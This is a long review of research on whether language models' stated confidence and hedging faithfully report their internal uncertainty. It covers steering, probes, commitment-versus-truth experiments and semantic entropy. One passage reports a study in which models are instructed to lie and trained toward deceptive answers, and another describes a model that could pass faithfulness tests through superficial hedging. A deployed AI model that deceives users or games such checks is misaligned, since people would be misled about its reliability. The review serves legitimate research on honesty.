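If stated confidence is a habit, some part of the network should produce high ratings largely regardless of the answer. Zhao and colleagues looked for such a part by measuring the difference between the output scores for high ratings (70 to 99) and low ones (0 to 30). In their 3-billion-parameter models, 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components were enough to reproduce most of the effect they were studying. Cutting those connections removed 74 to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

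They argue that a faithful rating should depend on the same parts of the network that retrieve facts, and should vary with the task. The parts they linked to the rating sat later in the network than those that retrieve facts, and were largely the same for every set of questions. This overlap between question sets is weaker evidence against faithfulness than it looks, because a faithful model would probably also use one mechanism to turn its estimates into numbers, whatever the subject. Stronger evidence is that these parts were largely insensitive to whether the answer was right.

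Zhao and colleagues, however, searched only among wrong answers where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. In other cases, the correct answer raised it. Their search was therefore designed to find a source of misplaced confidence, and they say that what they found is only part of how the model arrives at a rating.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* reports a similar bias on puzzles that don't require recalling facts. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. The model is asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, and the right answer is that it might be. On such puzzles, Qwen3 4B wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as certain.

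The researchers then amplified 20 features, or recurring patterns of activation, that were active when the model hedged correctly. This corrected 32 of 34 wrong assertions and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 wrong ratings. In those rating cases, the model had put an average probability of 95% on the "5", and amplifying the features barely shifted it. The test used one small model with its reasoning mode off, and the rating prompt did not have it answer the question first, which may have made the rating less meaningful. Still, the result suggests that, in some models, the number is more of a fixed habit than the wording is.

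### Hedging in words

That raises the question of whether hedges are more faithful than numbers. To find out, researchers have to put words and internal confidence on the same scale. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each response into separate claims and had another language model score how decisively the response states each one, from 0 to 1. They then sampled 20 more responses and took the share that agreed with the claim as the model's internal confidence in it. For a response with *N* claims, faithfulness is

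$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\right|$$

For the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", *F* is 0.95 if decisiveness is 1 for the occupation and 0.5 for the year, and internal confidence is 1 and 0.6 respectively. Without "possibly", decisiveness for the year rises to 1 and *F* drops to 0.80.

A model that is sure of most of its answers could score well by never hedging. The overall score, cMFG, prevents this by giving every level of internal confidence equal weight. For a model that never hedges, *F* equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 across all levels, so its cMFG is 0.5.

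Yona and colleagues introduced this score in 2024 and found low faithfulness in proprietary models on two sets of short questions. Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, because they stated most things without hedging even when their repeated answers disagreed. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts asking the models to express uncertainty. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%.

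These gains in score may only mean that the models hedge more. By the formula, decisiveness drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.67, not the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues give for a random level of decisiveness. A model that hedged every claim equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75 without helping the reader see which claims to doubt. The correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence is more informative, and across datasets it was clearly positive in only two of the 16 models. The scoring is also somewhat noisy, since the judge model's decisiveness ratings correlated with people's at about 0.67.

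A model's hedges might reliably track its internal confidence even if it uses them differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 90%, it would mislead new readers, but those who had learned the pattern could still infer its confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used these averages to predict its internal confidence on new questions. The predictions were typically off by 0.08 to 0.16 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The averages were also very similar across hedges. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, they varied by only about 8% around their mean, which helps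 to explain why its prediction errors were small.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, although it held up in Qwen3 1.7B. In many models, then, the presence of a hedge carries some information about internal confidence, but the choice of hedge carries much less.

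Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are perhaps the clearest case of learned style. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. On graduate-level questions, this training cut the decisiveness of Llama's wording from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79 when estimated from token probabilities, and from 0.84 to 0.89 when the estimate also used the model's hidden states. Qwen's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its token-probability estimate fell only from 0.91 to 0.82 and the other estimate barely changed. Both models had picked up the hesitations and self-corrections in R1's text, and their wording became far more doubtful without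 a matching drop in internal confidence.

Some of those hesitations may have a use other than reporting doubt, since "Wait, let me check that" can prompt a useful check even when the previous step was right. The result also depends on how internal confidence is measured. Across the reasoning models, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token-probability confidence over whole responses, but at only 0.10 with agreement across resampled steps. Prompts that had improved faithfulness scores in ordinary models made almost no difference to reasoning models on average.

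### Whether a poor readout can be repaired

Defenders of stated confidence can accept most of this and reply that the fault is in the reporting and can be fixed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that faithful reporting is easier than accuracy, because a model's own confidence can be computed from its weights and the model only has to put that one quantity into words.

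Miao and Ungar tried such a repair. For each question, their accuracy probe predicted how likely the model was to be right, and they steered the model towards that number while it gave its rating. They found the steering direction by comparing activations for high and low ratings of the same question, and set the strength by measuring on other questions how much a given amount of steering changed the rating. On maths problems, this cut calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on single questions also fell, from 20.2 to 10.5 points in Llama and by more in the other two.

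The repair shows that these models can express a much better number than they normally do, which counts against the idea that the numerical format is the obstacle. But the better number came from the probe, which learned from correctness labels, and the researchers supplied the link between its prediction and the rating. The steered rating is therefore faithful to the probe, but it reflects the model's own uncertainty only if the probe reads an estimate that the model uses, which is the point in dispute. Anyone with access to the activations could skip the steering and show users the probe's prediction.

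Other repairs have similar limits. Zhao and colleagues reduced Llama's calibration error on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018 by replacing the output of ten components with a fixed average. This removed a large upward bias, but ratings can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. The same method reduced the error by only 3% on a multiple-choice test. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's hedges to match a separate confidence signal, and notes that the result can't be better calibrated than that signal. The signal that worked best came from sampling several answers, so the rewritten hedges reflect how much those answers vary.

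A model could also learn to pass these tests without using its internal state. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a model that always hedges when a question mentions something rare. Its hedges would often match its internal confidence, because models tend to have low confidence about rare things. A researcher could detect this only by changing the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, and checking whether the hedge changed too.

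## The view that the stated number reports readiness to commit to an answer

Gemma's confidence ratings have an internal cause that exists before the model is asked for a rating and contains information that the answer probabilities don't, yet in most models the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. To reconcile these findings, Kumaran argues that stated confidence does report an internal state, but one that has more to do with whether the model will commit to its answer than with whether the answer is true. On this view, a model that gives 90% would be faithfully reporting something other than what the user asked about. Someone who used the number to choose which answers to check would find the ones the model was inclined to withhold, but would miss many of the wrong ones.

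### Rating first, deciding later

In the first phase of Kumaran's experiment, the model answers a question. In a separate call, it gets the question again with the line "Your previous answer" and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, using either one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. The prompts in this phase don't mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model gets the same question and answer in a new call and has to commit or abstain. A fictitious user sees the answer if the model commits and "I don't know" if it abstains. The standard prompt includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe than sorry.

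The design comes from experiments on rodents, in which an animal picks a side based on an odour and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. The animal's willingness to wait is the measure of its confidence. Kumaran instead collects the rating and the decision separately, so he can test what the rating predicts.

He tested four models without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to four-option multiple choice, and ten-option science and maths questions from MMLU-Pro. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83%. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

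For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculates what he calls the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. For Gemma 3's labelled ratings on SimpleQA, it was 0.79, while the AUROC for correctness was 0.56, a gap of +0.23. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, including four reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16. For answer probability, which was available for 23 combinations, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. The 46 combinations come from only eight models, so they are not 46 independent tests. But the gap for GPT-4o's stated confidence on SimpleQA stayed positive even when removing the warning from the prompt cut its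 abstention rate from 72% to 35%.

### Why a gap would appear anyway

A positive gap is compatible with a model that reports nothing except its estimate of the truth. Suppose that the estimate is perfectly calibrated and that the model commits whenever it is above 70%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | Commit |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | Abstain |

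Every committed answer has higher confidence than every withheld one, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. For correctness, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 800 pairs and the two tie in 1,000. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of (800 + 500) / 2,100, or 0.62. The gap is +0.38, even though the model used only an estimate of whether each answer was true. It arises because the estimate determines the decision, while answers with a calibrated confidence of 80% are still wrong one time in five.

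A less consistent model gives a more realistic figure. If it commits to 40 of the 50 answers it rated 80% and 10 of the 50 it rated 60%, the AUROC for abstention drops to 0.80 and the gap drops to +0.18, close to the average Kumaran found.

Kumaran raises this objection himself. The near-zero gap for answer probability doesn't refute it, because a signal that the model doesn't use directly for its decision may have no gap.

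### Removing what the two signals share

His main test is therefore a different one. For each combination of model and dataset, he fitted a straight line that predicts the rating from the answer probability, and kept what the line missed:

$$\text{remainder} = \text{stated confidence} - (a + b \times \text{answer probability})$$

If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 85%, the remainder is +15 points. These remainders make up most of the variation in stated confidence, since the predicted and stated values correlate only weakly.

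Kumaran uses it to compare two accounts. On the truth-only account, stated confidence is an estimate of truth plus noise. Answer probability stands in for the estimate, so the remainder should be noise and should predict nothing. On the commitment account, stated confidence is an estimate of truth plus a separate inclination to commit, so the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness. He also ran the test the other way round, removing from answer probability what it shares with stated confidence. The medians over the eight combinations, for labelled ratings, are these:

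| Signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Remainder of stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Remainder of answer probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence behaves as the commitment account predicts. It predicted abstention better than chance in all eight combinations but generally didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Numeric ratings gave a similar result in six of eight. Results were almost the same after controlling for the difficulty of each SimpleQA question, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 attempts.

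In the table, stated confidence and answer probability predicted abstention equally well. Stated confidence has the larger gap because it predicted correctness worse, so "tracks commitment more than correctness" describes a weakness at predicting correctness more than a special strength at predicting abstention. For anyone who can read the answer probabilities of a model that doesn't reason, stated confidence adds little information about correctness. When Kumaran used both signals to predict correctness, answer probability alone accounted for 42 to 87% of what the signals explained, and stated confidence typically added about 2%.

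In several combinations, the remainder of stated confidence scored below 0.5 for correctness, so higher values went with wrong answers. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence that the remainder doesn't carry extra information about truth. Coarse ratings probably cause some of this reversal. When many answers share a rating, subtracting the line ranks them in the opposite order to their answer probability. In an extreme case, which Kumaran sets aside, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100. Answer probability scored 0.80 for correctness there and the remainder scored 0.22, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal would give. The same effect lowers the remainder's score for abstention, so the finding that it predicts abstention is, if anything, understated.

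A bigger problem with the comparison is that the truth-only account can produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 answers each have an answer probability of 70%, and 70 of them are right. The model's own estimate is 80% for half of them and 60% for the other half, and these errors are unrelated to which answers are right. The model states its estimate and commits when it is above 70%. Subtracting the answer probability from the stated number leaves +10 or −10 points. This remainder predicts the decision perfectly and correctness not at all, yet it is only error in the model's estimate of whether the answer is right, not a separate inclination to commit.

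In Kumaran's version of the truth-only account, the model abstains when its rating, including any noise, falls below a threshold. Noise that pushes the rating across the threshold therefore changes the decision too. This conflicts with Kumaran's expectation that noise predicts nothing, which would be right if the noise entered only as the model produced its rating.

The residual test does rule out a weaker explanation, that the surplus in stated confidence is only noise in the reporting. The rating and the decision came from separate calls, so an error confined to one could not have predicted the other. Both must depend on something that answer probability doesn't capture and that is mostly uninformative about correctness. Correlations of this kind can't settle whether to call this shared factor readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of truth.

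### Answer probability as a stand-in for evidence

The residual test also depends on answer probability being a good measure of the model's evidence, which it seems to be in simple tasks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed models pairs of patches and asked which had the higher contrast. They measured the gap between the output scores for the two answers. If this gap reflects noisy evidence, then as the correct answer becomes more obvious, the gap should grow on correct trials and shrink on errors, because noise can then favor the wrong answer only narrowly. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern for contrast, size and shape, and when judging which of two cities had more people.

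In the contrast task, the decision to commit followed the same evidence. The researchers told Qwen to abstain unless its answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It abstained on 87.7% of trials. A simple rule that abstained at the same rate, on the trials with the smallest score differences, matched Qwen's choices on 91.6% of trials, compared with about 78% expected by chance. The answers Qwen committed to were right 99.95% of the time, but 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also right. Its readiness to commit in this task mostly reflected the evidence for its answer, with a far stricter threshold than the instructions asked for.

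The same researchers also blurred pictures of several objects and asked the models to compare counts or say whether an object was present. The score difference still predicted correctness, but it no longer shrank on errors. The researchers can't tell whether the scores stopped reflecting the evidence or whether blur was a poor measure of it. So the assumption behind the residual test is best supported for simple judgements and less certain for the science questions in MMLU-Pro.

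This view is weakest for reasoning models. Such a model has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability of the final token is close to 1 even if the reasoning included doubts. Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length, asked for the current answer, and measured the probabilities there. On SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions, these probabilities predicted correctness barely better than chance, and he had to measure them after the reasoning had ended instead.

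Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on, using four datasets. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16 and a value of +0.27 for Qwen on SuperGPQA. But in four of the seven combinations where he had both signals, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did, the reverse of the ranking in the other models. After he controlled for answer probability and correctness, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. This is weak support for the view because answer probability appears to be a poor measure of evidence in these models. Controlling for a poor measure removes little of the evidence, so we would expect a large remainder on either account.

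Which signal performs better also depends on the task. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares stated scores with scores taken from the label tokens in safety and hallucination detection, with the threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms. Stated scores detected 15.5% of the cases with reasoning on and 10% with it off, and the token scores did better than either.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole reasoning might give a better measure. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between stated confidence and a token-probability gap across the reasoning of one 32-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation was exactly 1, which suggests that the paper compared a few grouped averages, so the correlation may be much weaker for single answers. These averages are also biased. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), they distinguished between questions better than between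 right and wrong answers to the same question, in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, so they probably reflect how hard a question is as well as how well the model has answered it.

Repeating the residual test with agreement across samples in place of answer probability would also be a useful check, especially for reasoning models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it sorted answers into groups whose accuracy differed more.

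### The later decision in the activations

Kumaran also looked for the commitment in Gemma 4's activations. He gave the model a question, its options and its previous answer, and recorded the activations at the token just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe trained on these activations predicted the model's later decision whether to abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two ratings and the answer probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contain information about it that these signals lack. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68. Gemma 3 gave similar results, with 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

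There are two reasons to expect a probe to predict Gemma's decision more easily than the correctness of its answer. Gemma always gave its most probable output, so the text of the decision prompt fully determined the decision, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The decision prompt also begins with nearly the same text that produced the probe's activations, so Gemma can draw on almost the same activations when it decides. A probe should therefore predict the decision well whether those activations hold an inclination to commit or a fallible estimate of truth.

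A probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct can instead track whether the model settles on that answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B to predict whether its first answer to a question was right, then used the probe without retraining while a simulated user replied. The probe's reading rose when the model switched to the correct answer, as it should, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model repeated a wrong answer. The result held on new questions for Qwen and partly for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

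In Tran's conversations, Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user went on talking, even when the user only asked it to answer again and accuracy stayed flat. This is some evidence against the commitment view, because a number that reported how ready the model was to stand by its answer should not have fallen when the model kept its answer. But keeping an answer under questioning and choosing to show it to a user are different behaviours, and the same disposition may not govern both.

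Kumaran's causal evidence comes from steering. He took the direction between Gemma 4's low-rated and high-rated answers and removed the component aligned with a similar direction for answer probability. He then added the remainder, or its reverse, at the last token of the decision prompt. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma abstained on only 15% of questions without steering.

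So activations specific to stated confidence can change the decision. But the direction specific to answer probability changed it too, and a model that bases its decision on an estimate of whether its answer is true would also abstain more if someone lowered that estimate. The experiment covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar (a cosine of about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate them.

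### A shared state or a shared method

Rating and abstaining share a task format as well as, possibly, an internal state. In both cases, the prompt shows the question with an answer labelled as the model's own, and the model judges that answer with a short label. Answer probability comes from a different prompt, in which the model chooses an answer rather than judging one. Psychologists know that two questionnaires completed in the same way tend to correlate partly because they share a format. Here, anything that makes the written answer look good, or biases the model toward answers labelled as its own, would raise both the rating and the chance of committing.

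The box puzzles in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* showed that format can matter, but also that confidence ratings and abstentions can be inconsistent even when the format is the same. The shared method is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the earlier abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, the model could abstain while answering, with no previous answer on display, and stated confidence still predicted abstention independently of answer probability.

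A more direct approach is to ask a model about truth and commitment separately. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three open models rate how likely an answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. When the prompt told the models to give a false answer, the truth rating fell much further than the defence rating. Qwen3 32B's truth rating dropped by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The truth ratings stayed low when the model saw the same answer in a new conversation without the instruction to lie. Training Qwen to prefer unethical options could also raise its commitment to deceptive answers without a matching rise in its truth rating.

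These models can evidently express something about an answer's truth that differs from their readiness to defend it. That counts against a strong version of the commitment view, which holds that every confidence rating reports readiness, whatever the question asks. But a model told to lie can usually identify its answer as false. An honest mistake is harder for it to identify, so the two ratings might well move together in that case. Asad and colleagues also point out that both ratings are self-reports, which don't show what the model believes or whether it would keep its answer under challenge.

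### Changing the stakes

The experiment most likely to separate the two readings would change the cost of a mistake while keeping the question, the answer and the evidence the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a setting that comes close. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model with confidence *c* gains on average by answering only if

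$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. A model that is 70% sure should commit in the first case and abstain in the second. Its stated confidence should stay at 70% in both cases if it estimates the probability that its answer is correct, but should fall as the penalty rises if it reports readiness to commit.

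Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that neither stated confidence nor the models' decisions changed much. The models kept answering almost everything, even when told to use their confidence to decide. Their readiness to commit apparently stayed the same, so a number that reported it would have too. The steady confidence therefore doesn't favor the truth reading over the readiness reading.

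The test therefore needs a model whose decisions respond to the stakes. Some models do respond to wording. GPT-4o's abstention rate changed when Kumaran dropped his warning. He always collected the ratings before the model saw either version of the abstention prompt, so a natural next step is to give the warning first and then ask for the rating. The warning would have to mention only the consequences of a mistake. Kumaran's also told the model that some questions had no correct option, which should lower an honest estimate that an answer is true. The decision should also come in a separate call that doesn't show the earlier answer, so that it shares less of the rating's format.

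If the ratings fell as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, with accuracy unchanged, that would be strong evidence that they report readiness to commit. If the model's decisions changed but the ratings stayed the same, stated confidence would look like an estimate that the model uses to decide, and errors in the estimate would carry over into the decision. A defender of the commitment view could reply that the model forms its readiness before it considers the stakes. But if the model forms its readiness without regard to the penalty and then weighs the two against each other, that readiness would be hard to tell apart from a poor estimate of the chance of being right.

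## The view that the distribution of answers is the better evidence

Kumaran's results don't show whether a stated confidence reports readiness to commit to an answer or a poor estimate of the truth. One response is to look at how the model spreads probability over possible answers instead of asking how confident it is. A model that gives one answer 95% of the probability, or repeats it in 19 of 20 attempts, has settled on that answer, whatever confidence it states afterwards.

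The main argument for this view comes from how models learn. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, and the penalty is larger the lower the probability it gave the actual token. When the text answers a factual question, pretraining therefore directly penalizes the model for giving that answer a low probability. But it never compares a phrase like "I'm 90% sure" with how often the model itself is right.

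Some early results fit this argument. Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.738 across 12 question sets, compared with 0.548 for its stated confidence.

### Calibration before and after human feedback

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, so the researchers could read the probability the model assigned to each answer from the probability of its letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

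The multiple-choice format helped the models' calibration. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing that option. A model can pick among concrete options just by judging which is most likely, so good calibration there doesn't show that it can tell when all of them are wrong.

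Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on models with further training on human feedback. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate tests. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to Calibration Ledger's summary, *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice tests were well calibrated before human-feedback training and less so afterwards.

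Tian and colleagues found that human-feedback training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generally worsened both calibration and a measure of how well the model's probabilities pick out right answers. Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature can repair some of this damage, but it mostly leaves the second problem in place.

### Why the answers might be calibrated at all

Pretraining penalises individual tokens, so it isn't obvious why a model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose a mechanism. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its average penalty by scaling down every wording of the favoured meaning until they total 60%, and scaling up everything else to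 match. The part of the penalty that depends on this split would fall from 0.696 to 0.673:

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696, \qquad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$$

Training that minimises the penalty should achieve such an easy gain if the model can make the change. To make it, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up giving each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated about meanings exactly when no gains of this type remain. They assume that pretraining removes these gains, and have only partial proofs that it does.

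The account predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. It doesn't predict calibration when models reason at length first, because a model often can't predict the answer its reasoning will reach, or after instruction training, which optimizes for a different goal. To test this, the researchers sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and used another model to reduce each reply to a short answer. Only base models giving short answers or single sentences were reliably calibrated.

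This supports the view by giving a good reason why the distribution of answers can measure uncertainty. But the conditions exclude most of the models people now use, which have had instruction training and often reason before they answer.

### What the gap between two answer scores represents

A calibrated probability could come from a rough preference that happens to match accuracy. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues ask whether a language model's answer scores behave like an ideal observer's internal evidence. An ideal observer is a standard model of someone who makes optimal use of noisy information.

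This observer works like the first-order model of confidence, in which one noisy reading of the evidence determines both the answer and the confidence in it. If Δ is the strength of the evidence, positive when it favours answer A and negative when it favours answer B, the reading is

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of *d* gives the answer, and confidence increases as *d* gets further from zero. Neuroscientists use the term "statistical decision confidence" for the probability that the answer is right given *d*.

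Kumaran and colleagues used the difference between the output scores for the two answers, LD = ℓ<sub>A</sub> − ℓ<sub>B</sub>, as a candidate for *d*. Language models lack the noise term, since the same picture always produces the same scores. The researchers therefore made many pictures with the same contrast difference but different random textures, and the variation between pictures took the place of noise. They looked for four signatures:

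1. The more the evidence favours A, the more often the model chooses A.
2. LD rises with Δ, from negative values when the evidence favours B to positive values when it favours A.
3. Among pictures of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap between the scores are more likely to be right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors.

A crude preference score could easily show the first two. The third and fourth are stricter, and the fourth is the least intuitive. Suppose that the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and compare the average distance of *d* from zero on correct trials and on errors:

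| Evidence (Δ) | Share of errors | Average distance, correct | Average distance, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the evidence is strong, only an extreme burst of noise causes an error. A burst much larger than needed is even rarer, so a wrong reading usually lands just past zero.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures in the contrast task. The slope of the score gap against the contrast difference was +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors. The gap also helped predict correctness beyond what the difficulty of the picture could explain. Contrast difference alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the score gap alone with 0.907, and both together with 0.926. Two Gemma models and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, except that the slope on errors was flat for Gemma 3 12B in the contrast task.

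A signal can follow the expected pattern and still be weak. When Qwen judged which of two cities had more people, the gap rose with the population difference on correct trials (slope +0.304) and fell on errors (−0.145), yet its AUROC was only 0.59. The scores may well have reflected what little evidence Qwen had.

The pattern did not hold in complex visual reasoning, where the models counted or looked for objects in increasingly blurred scenes. The score gap still improved predictions of correctness, raising AUROC from 0.666 to 0.726 in Qwen's counting task. But its slope on errors was approximately flat in three of the four analyses and slightly positive (+0.059) in Qwen's counting task. These results are inconclusive because blur removes information without favouring either answer.

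The shape of the noise distribution also matters. If the probability of larger noise values fell exponentially with their size, the average overshoot past zero would be the same however strong the evidence was, and even an ideal observer's confidence on errors would stay flat as the evidence got stronger. A flat line is therefore weak evidence against the account, though a rising line would be harder to explain.

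The signatures also can't show whether the score gap reflects the reliability of the evidence. If it doesn't, the same gap will correspond to lower accuracy when the input is less reliable. A temperature fitted on clear pictures would then produce overconfident probabilities on poor ones. Testing this would require varying reliability separately from the strength of the evidence, which the experiments didn't do.

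### From wordings to meanings

All these tasks had two short answers. In free text, a model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer. Asked for the capital of France, it might give 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 25% to "The capital of France is Paris". No single reply has a probability above 40%, though the model is certain of the answer. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings, which are usually far too many to list.

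Semantic entropy estimates it by sampling. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the method in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal took it further in *Nature* in 2024. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, apply it like this. They draw ten answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and counts two as equivalent if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group *k*,

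$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and seven answers say Canberra, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

Semantic entropy is in nats here because the logarithm is natural. For ten answers, it ranges from zero if they all agree to 2.30 if they all differ. Agreement across samples would be 0.7 in this example, and it would still be 0.7 if the other three answers each named a different city. Semantic entropy would rise to 0.94 in that case, because it also depends on how scattered those three answers are.

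Ten samples give a fairly rough estimate. If a model names Canberra 70% of the time in the long run, the share of Canberra answers in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. More samples reduce this error but take more computation.

Semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and all ten sampled answers say Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten correctly said Canberra.

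### Confident, consistent errors

Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much less common as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

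On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected wrong answers that hardly vary and compared them with correct answers that sometimes vary. The results for other methods are more informative. Average token probability did little better, at 0.46 to 0.63.

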